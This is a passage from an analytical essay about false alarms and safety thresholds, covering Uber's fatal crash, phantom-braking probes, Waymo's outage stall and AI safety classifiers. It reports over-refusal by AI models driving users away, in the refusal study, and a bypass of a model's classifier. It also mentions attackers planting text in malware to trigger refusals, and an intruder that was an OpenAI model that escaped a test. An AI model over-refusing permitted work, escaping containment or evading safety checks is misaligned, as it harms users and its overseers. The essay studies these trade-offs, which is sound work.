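After the pause, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether. By then it couldn't, so the car barely slowed before it hit her. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was 22 metres from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. Even if it had begun braking at once, Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up meant it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised that limit fourfold, which would have lowered that speed to a little over 20 mph.

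The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever the self-driving system was on. The stated reasons were that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. False alarms weren't among them. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with the factory system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

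With the factory system off, the operator was the last protection. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and a few months earlier Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. People tend to stop watching closely when a system keeps working, which the Board calls automation complacency. Anthropic's testers similarly approved dangerous commands that appeared among dozens of harmless ones.

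The Board said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The Board thought a brief pause might be technically reasonable in a system under development, but it found that Uber had made testing more dangerous by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable.

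After the crash, Uber shortened the pause in steps, testing the effect, and then removed it. It reported that false alarms did not cause more hard braking. It also changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. The pause may therefore have been unnecessary, but Uber was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before. Braking distance at 25 mph is less than a third of that at 45 mph, so the system can collect more evidence before it has to brake.

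Press reports suggested a commercial motive for the original settings. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites two anonymous sources who told The Information that Uber had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also cites Timothy Lee of Ars Technica, who reported that Uber was in a hurry to carry paying passengers by the end of the year and explained that less unnecessary braking makes rides more comfortable. The Board's report supports the concern about false alarms, but the evidence for the commercial motive comes from the press.

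### Investigations of unexpected braking

Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react to an imminent collision. When a car slows for no apparent reason, drivers often call it phantom braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has investigated several manufacturers over complaints of phantom braking. NHTSA starts with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can demand a recall.

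The figures below come from NHTSA's notices on Tesla (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026), Daimler (*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025) and two smaller Honda models (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*). The figures for the larger Honda case come from Carrier Management (2024), and those for Volkswagen come from *Volkswagen Preliminary Evaluation PE23017*.

| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reported crashes | Latest step |
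|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37 | 0 | Closed without action, June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–22 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 1.0 | 47 | Upgraded, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 | Upgraded, January 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2018–19 | Not given | 264 | Unknown | 2 | Upgraded for 2019 models |
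| Daimler trucks, 2017–22 | 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 | Upgraded, October 2025 |

Tesla had by far the most reports per vehicle, but none involved a crash. About 7% of the reports on Daimler's trucks involved a crash, and one involved a death, even though Daimler described most of the false activations as very brief, slowing the truck by only 5 mph. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to danger. The rates aren't strictly comparable, since manufacturers may collect complaints differently. The Tesla case also concerned cruise control and driver-assistance features, which are separate from its emergency braking.

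Tesla drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022, and reports of the braking later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

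The decline is encouraging, but complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity about recalls and the investigation. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little danger to drivers, but stressed that it had not ruled out a defect. Its notice doesn't include data on whether the updated cars brake later, or less often, for real obstacles.

Honda owners had more trouble getting the company to accept that there was a problem. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints directly, and many of these owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the problem or had called it normal. Honda suggested that some customers didn't understand the system's limitations. Owners began suing in 2018, and Carscoops reports that they lost after more than eight years. Honda argued that their claims didn't reflect how the system commonly performed on the road.

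According to the Miami Herald, some of these owners had stopped driving their cars, even though they could have switched the system off with a button.

In July 2026, Honda told dealers to update the software on many of the same cars. The first version of Honda's *Product Update* (2026) attributed unexpected slowing to "software programming issues". A week later, Honda reissued the bulletin without that explanation and said the update was meant "to enhance driver experience" by changing when, or how much, the car slows down. Neither version gives a false-braking rate or results from tests on real hazards, so owners can't tell whether Honda made the system better at distinguishing real hazards from false ones or just raised its threshold for braking.

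Some Daimler trucks had a different braking system, Wabco OnGuard, and a significantly lower rate of claims than trucks of the same models and years with Daimler's own system. This suggests that much of the false braking came from the design or settings of Daimler's system, although owners who chose Wabco may have used their trucks differently. NHTSA would also need to compare how many real obstacles each system misses.

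NHTSA compared models in the Volkswagen case too. It found that unexpected braking in the 2018 Atlas was about as common as in similar Volkswagens, and pursued only the 2019 version. Comparing models can identify an unusually bad one but can't show whether the normal rate is acceptable.

### How the US braking rule treats both errors

NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking requires tests for both missed obstacles and false activation. New cars must respond to an imminent collision with another vehicle at up to 90 mph and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

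The rule tests for false activation in two test-track scenarios. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches during roadworks, which may falsely register on radar as an obstacle. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if its automatic braking adds at least 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to any braking by the driver.

These tests can catch a crude system that brakes for every piece of metal, but they can't measure how often a car will brake unnecessarily in everyday traffic. Neither scenario resembles the sunny, shadowed highways in the Tesla complaints. A few successful runs also provide almost no evidence about an error that might occur once in 10,000 hours.

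*Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024) reports automakers' objection that the rule would make false alarms more common. They had an interest in looser requirements, but the objection is plausible. At 30 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 13 metres to stop. At 90 mph it needs about 115 metres, so it has to start braking much further from a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. At that distance, the sensors have less detail and the other vehicle has more time to move out of the way.

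The rule was due to take effect for new cars on 1 September 2029. In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying it to 1 September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presented the delay as a way to ensure a safe rollout. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, argued that the technology had progressed less than expected and that manufacturers needed time to make it reliable and trusted.

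Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. It found the decision odd because the government was also trying to speed up deployment of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking. To choose between the two dates, NHTSA would have to weigh the crashes that better braking could prevent in those two years against the harm from extra false alarms. Morrison and the campaigners didn't estimate either in the reasons they gave.

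### Waymo and the San Francisco power failure

Uber's system relied on an operator who had to notice the danger without an alert. Waymo's driverless taxis can send a request for help, which caused a different problem on 20 December 2025. A power failure that day affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights at major junctions. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

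Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion.

This is a cascade in which people are the second stage, and it failed because many cars needed help at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If five arrive each minute, hardly anyone waits. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front. A company that plans for the average number of requests can therefore run reliably on most days but suddenly come to a standstill during an outage.

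Stopped cars can also make the queue harder to clear. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as a separate problem. Waymo eventually paused service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

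Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new. They had worked in smaller outages, but the company decided they no longer suited the size of its fleet. By early January 2026, it was giving all its cars more information about regional power failures so that they could cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights were out, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

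The extra information could reduce unnecessary stops without making the cars less careful. A single dark signal might be a local fault or a mistake by the car's cameras. If the car has data showing that the whole district has lost power, the outage becomes a much more likely explanation, and there is less reason to request confirmation. But Waymo may also have lowered the level of certainty a car needs to cross without confirmation.

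The 7,000 successful crossings don't help outsiders tell these changes apart, because Waymo didn't publish how many crossings needed confirmation or how long the cars waited. Its announcement also doesn't include how often the cars failed to give way at dark signals before and after the update, so outsiders can't use it to determine whether more decisive driving leads to more traffic violations.

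### Who can see the effect of a change

Of these changes, Uber's removal of action suppression has the clearest record of step-by-step measurement, and it made the car brake more readily. Before the crash, people outside the company could not easily have known about the pause. Tesla and Honda changed their software after many complaints, and Waymo did so after its cars visibly blocked streets. All three companies may have measured the effects internally, but they published too little for outsiders to judge how the changes affected protection.

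Drivers notice false braking immediately, but they rarely find out that a new version would brake later for a child in the road, because most will never face that situation. If a manufacturer makes its system less sensitive, complaints can fall within weeks, while any increase in serious crashes might take years to show up in the statistics. Falling complaints can therefore make the change look like a complete success.

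A developer can check for both false alarms and missed hazards before release by running new software on recordings of ordinary drives and of real or staged emergencies. Uber did part of this after the Tempe crash. In its simulation of the crash, the revised software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her.

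## How wrong blocks, workarounds and looser thresholds act on one another

Car manufacturers, AI companies and social media platforms all hear about wrong blocks long before they can measure the harm their checks miss. Users respond to wrong blocks by complaining and finding workarounds, which leads the company to change the check. That change then affects how many people avoid the check.

### The feedback loop

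A company can respond to complaints and workarounds by loosening the threshold, improving the check or exempting some users. Meta mostly loosened its thresholds in 2025, while Anthropic did all three in 2026.

A visible failure pushes a company back toward stricter checks. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's classifier after a reported bypass, and Uber removed its braking delay after a fatal crash. Because such failures are rare, a company may loosen a check in several small steps and then tighten it all at once. A company also learns little from a few years without a failure about whether the loosening was safe. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 2% a year with a strict check and 5% with a looser one. The chance of three years without a failure is then 94% with the strict check and 86% with the looser one.

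It is hard to measure whether refusals make people leave, because people who get refusals tend to ask different questions from people who don't. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat logs to compare how often users sent another message in each case. In seven of the 13 sets of conversations with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The effect was largest for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six sets showed no clear effect, though in one of them users may have continued more often after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent people retrying.

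The study is good evidence that refusals drive some users away and that the size of the effect depends on the product and its users. But the models are old, and the study covers only prompts with some sign of risk, so some of the refusals were correct. A user who stopped writing may have gone to another provider or given up.

### A simple model of protection

A check can stop only the harmful activity that reaches it. If avoidance is the share of harmful activity that never reaches the check, then:

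protection = recall × (1 − avoidance)

| | Strict check | Looser check |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 85% |
| Avoidance | 25% | 5% |
| Protection | 71% | 81% |

In this example the looser check stops more harm, even though it misses three times as large a share of the harm it examines. The two checks would stop the same amount if 15% of activity avoided the strict one, since each would then stop about 81% of harm (0.95 × 0.85). Loosening a check stops more harm when the share of activity under it grows by a larger factor than recall shrinks. Here the share grows by a factor of 1.27 and recall shrinks by a factor of 1.12.

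These numbers are illustrative. No published study has measured how avoidance of an AI safety check changes with its threshold, so nobody knows the best threshold for any real product.

A company could also measure avoidance incorrectly by counting sessions instead of dangerous actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permissions bypassed, but those sessions may contain more or less than a quarter of the dangerous actions. If they contained 40%, a check that caught 95% of the dangerous actions in the other sessions would catch only 57% of the total.

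The formula also assumes that activity outside the check has no protection. Suppose instead that another check with 60% recall covers that activity, perhaps at a different provider. Total protection is then 86% with the strict check and 84% with the looser one, which reverses the result. A company worried about driving people away therefore needs to know where they go.

### What research on warnings adds

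Researchers who study warnings have worked on a similar problem since at least the 1980s. Paté‐Cornell (1986) proposed a method for choosing a warning threshold that accounts for people's memory of earlier false alerts. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applied the idea to weather forecasts. People can't ignore a block as they can a warning, so the equivalent response is to avoid the check.

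In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, a forecaster issues a warning whenever the probability of a storm exceeds a threshold t. All probabilities are equally common, and the share of warnings that people act on is also t, so people trust a forecaster who warns only when nearly certain. Warnings then precede a share 1 − t² of the losses, which corresponds to recall. If taking action costs almost nothing, the share of losses prevented is t × (1 − t²):

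| Threshold for a warning | Losses preceded by a warning | Warnings people act on | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 58% | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

The best threshold is about 58%. If people acted on every warning, it would be close to zero, because precautions are so little burden in this version. A forecaster who ignored people's reactions would therefore set the threshold far too low.

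Roulston and Smith also modelled rarer events and people with different levels of tolerance for false alarms. Raising the threshold reduced the expected cost by more than half in the best case, where confident forecasts were fairly common and people were only slightly intolerant. When events were rare and people very intolerant, it reduced the cost by less than 5%, because such people act only on near-certain warnings, which the forecaster can almost never give.

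AI companies look for very rare harm, so they may be closer to the second situation. If so, moving the threshold won't help them much, and they would do better to build a classifier that can make confident predictions more often. But Roulston and Smith chose their compliance curves for convenience and say the real relationship is poorly understood.

### The seat-belt interlock

The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reviews studies from the 1970s in which researchers measured most of this loop in American cars. Cars from the 1973 model year had a buzzer and a light to remind people to wear seat belts. In August 1973, NHTSA began requiring new cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had pulled out or fastened their belts.

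Observers in six urban areas found that 28% of drivers wore belts in 1973 cars, which had the buzzer, compared with 59% in 1974 cars with the interlock. A study in 19 cities found 67% belt use in the interlock cars. At least a third of drivers were evidently getting around the interlock, but it still more than doubled belt use. By the formula, about 72% of drivers would have had to get around the interlock before it did no better than the buzzer.

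Many owners of 1974 cars disconnected or learned to trick the interlock that kept the engine from starting until seat belts were fastened. A later survey reported by Automotive Fleet found belt use of only 29.2% in those cars. A company that measures how often users get around an AI safety check only in the first months after tightening it may also overestimate its lasting protection, because more users may learn workarounds later.

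NHTSA had done little testing beforehand. The only study it had funded used rental cars, and renters are less likely than owners to tamper with equipment. Even so, a third of the renters in the study said they would disconnect such a system in their own cars.

Congress then banned NHTSA from requiring interlocks or continuous buzzers. NHTSA replaced them with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. The new reminder had no detectable effect in a test on rental cars, where 13.1% of drivers with it wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The same test found that a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up would work better. The law allowed such a light, but NHTSA kept the weaker standard, which was still in force 30 years later.

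The seat-belt interlock stopped every unbelted driver, including people who only wanted to let the engine idle, whereas a classifier guesses who is in danger. But the interlock still shows that a strict check can work well despite many workarounds, and that a backlash can lead regulators to pass over a good compromise and adopt something nearly useless.

### Accidents and deliberate misuse

The protection formula fits accidents best. A programmer who switches off a coding agent's safety check usually wants to work faster and doesn't want to delete anything important. If the check interrupts less, the programmer has less reason to switch it off, so it can screen more of the agent's mistakes.

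Someone who wants to build a weapon will look for a way around the check at any threshold. They can't switch off a classifier that runs on the provider's servers, so they have to disguise the request or get help elsewhere. Recall already counts disguised requests that get through as misses. Loosening the check may bring back frustrated biologists, but it won't bring back many attackers for the check to screen. The company therefore gives up recall and gets little in return.

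For deliberate misuse, it matters more what an attacker can do after a block. Let s be the chance that a blocked attacker gets equally useful help elsewhere. Then:

share of attacks prevented = recall × (1 − s)

If no blocked attackers succeed through a workaround, raising recall from 85% to 95% prevents 10 more attacks in every 100. If 80% of them do, it prevents only two more, but harmless users face the same number of additional wrong blocks.

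The value of s differs between attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model or find a foreign substitute, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is easily available. Defenders also need time to find substitutes. In the paper's main example, a sophisticated attacker takes about 1.05 years on average and a defender about 1.43. The model assumes exponential waiting times, so 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after one year.

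Commey proves that, in this model, restricting access gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. A company may still have reason to keep its restrictions, because they may stop opportunistic attackers. Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to publishing the AI model with minimal restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations that assumed the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of those that assumed the most.

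The model's inputs are assumptions, and Commey found that the results depend heavily on the ranges chosen for them. The model is also about whether to publish a system, while a safety margin only limits some uses of it. But a margin that blocks both attackers and defenders raises the same question of which group can replace the lost help sooner.

A coding agent may delete files by accident or help someone break into a bank. A company can check for accidents and misuse separately, with a looser threshold for accidents that users would otherwise leave unguarded and a stricter one for misuse where attackers have no good alternative.

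### The case for a wide safety margin

The best argument for a wide margin is that a company can undo a wrong block but not a catastrophe. A student who can't get an answer about proteins today can get it tomorrow or from another model, but people may die if a classifier lets through the missing step in making a pathogen.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* discusses a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described several attempts to use its models for biological research that could have harmful applications. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in each case. The attempts suggest that some people with worrying projects try a guarded model even though unrestricted ones exist, so s is probably well below 100%. But Anthropic could report only the cases it detected.

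The argument for a wide margin is strongest when users can't switch the check off and attackers have no good substitute. Anthropic's tests suggested that attackers had no good substitute for Fable 5's help with biology. The argument is much weaker for accidents. In the earlier example, a strict check lets through more catastrophes than the looser one once avoidance exceeds 15%, so someone who cared only about preventing catastrophes would choose the looser one.

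A wrong block also can't always be undone. In a trial described by Penn Medicine, hospital software warned doctors against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it more dangerous. One group got an alert that was almost impossible to override, and 57.2% of those alerts led to the desired response, meaning the doctor didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. The figure was 13.5% in the group with the usual procedure.

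The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because the strict alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. None was harmed, but a longer delay might have hurt someone. The trial measured whether doctors changed their orders, which is only indirect evidence of how many patients the alert protected. The board could identify the four patients whose treatment was delayed, but nobody could identify a patient who had avoided a dangerous bleed because of the alert.

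### The case for a narrow safety margin

Supporters of a narrow margin argue that safety checks slow defenders down while attackers use models without restrictions. Bianco adds that state-sponsored hackers switched to models on their own computers after AI companies banned them, and that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. According to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, some attackers put text in their malware to trigger refusals, so that a defender's AI system won't analyse it. A wide margin makes this trick easier because more kinds of text set off the check. WWT sells technology services to companies, and like Cisco it benefits when customers worry about their defences.

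Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the company's own account of the break-in that Bianco uses as an example. Commercial models blocked the team's requests because they contained real attack commands, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours instead of the usual days and kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house.

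The blocks therefore delayed Hugging Face at the start but didn't prevent a quick investigation, because it could find a substitute model almost immediately. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a model ready before an attack, and says its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

The case also isn't evidence that criminals prefer open-weight models, since the intruder was an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. Better evidence comes from governments. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand believe it is no longer possible to keep AI's hacking abilities away from malicious users.

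If they are right, s is high for hacking, and blocking routine defensive work prevents few attacks. That supports a narrow margin in cybersecurity, at least for tasks open-weight models already do well, but not in biology unless attackers can get equally good help there too. As open-weight models improve, a margin that once made sense can become too wide even if the check itself stays the same.

### Which responses break the loop

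A company can break the loop by giving people less reason to avoid the check without letting more harm through. A better classifier does this by making fewer wrong blocks while catching the same share of harmful requests. But it can't identify who has permission to attack a system. Attackers will also look for its new weaknesses, so the company has to keep improving it.

A slower second check also works, but people who often have to wait for it may still switch it off or go elsewhere, as some developers did with Microsoft's default filter.

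A company can also make each block less disruptive, for example by letting an agent try another route or sending the question to a weaker model. Suppose this cuts avoidance of the strict check in the earlier example from 25% to 10%, while recall stays at 95%. Protection then rises from 71% to 86%, above the looser check's 81%. Using a weaker model works only if it is good enough for the user and can't give an attacker the same dangerous help.

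Hospitals do something similar when they interrupt doctors only for serious problems. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe drug-interaction alerts where the software ranked alerts by severity, and 34% where it didn't. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and if the software didn't let doctors override the most severe alerts, acceptance would be 100% whether or not doctors paid more attention.

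Verified-access programmes, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's for security professionals, break the cycle of wrong blocks and workarounds for the people admitted to them. CTech points out that no single signal can prove good intentions, so a company needs several kinds of evidence, such as who the user is and whether they have authority over the system they are testing. Users outside these programmes still face the ordinary threshold and have the same reasons to leave.

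Some evidence from hospitals suggests that people respond better to alarms when thresholds are fitted to individual patients. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 participants who used standard patient-monitor settings with 15 who used settings adjusted to each patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. The study was small, and responding to a larger share of alarms doesn't necessarily mean catching more emergencies.

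Loosening the threshold alone can increase protection against accidents if enough people stop working around the check. Otherwise, complaints fall for a while but more harm gets through, and the company has to tighten the check again after the next visible failure.

Small exemptions can also accumulate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examines nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks on computers. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, such as one for a particular program. For example, one rule raised an alert whenever Microsoft's antivirus software upgraded itself and replaced its scheduled tasks, so a maintainer excluded changes made by the computer's own account.

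Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. About 87% of exclusions were still in place three years later. Maintainers kept exclusions just as often when the rule they applied to was the collection's only protection against a type of attack. An attacker without special privileges could exploit 64% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name by choosing the right filename.

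Dhananjeyan and U don't show how many attacks this let through, and many of the exclusions were probably sensible. But false alarms give people a reason to add exclusions, and nobody is responsible for removing them later. The same could happen with the allow-rules programmers write for coding agents. A company could give each exemption an expiry date and start by reviewing those that are broad and easy for an attacker to exploit.
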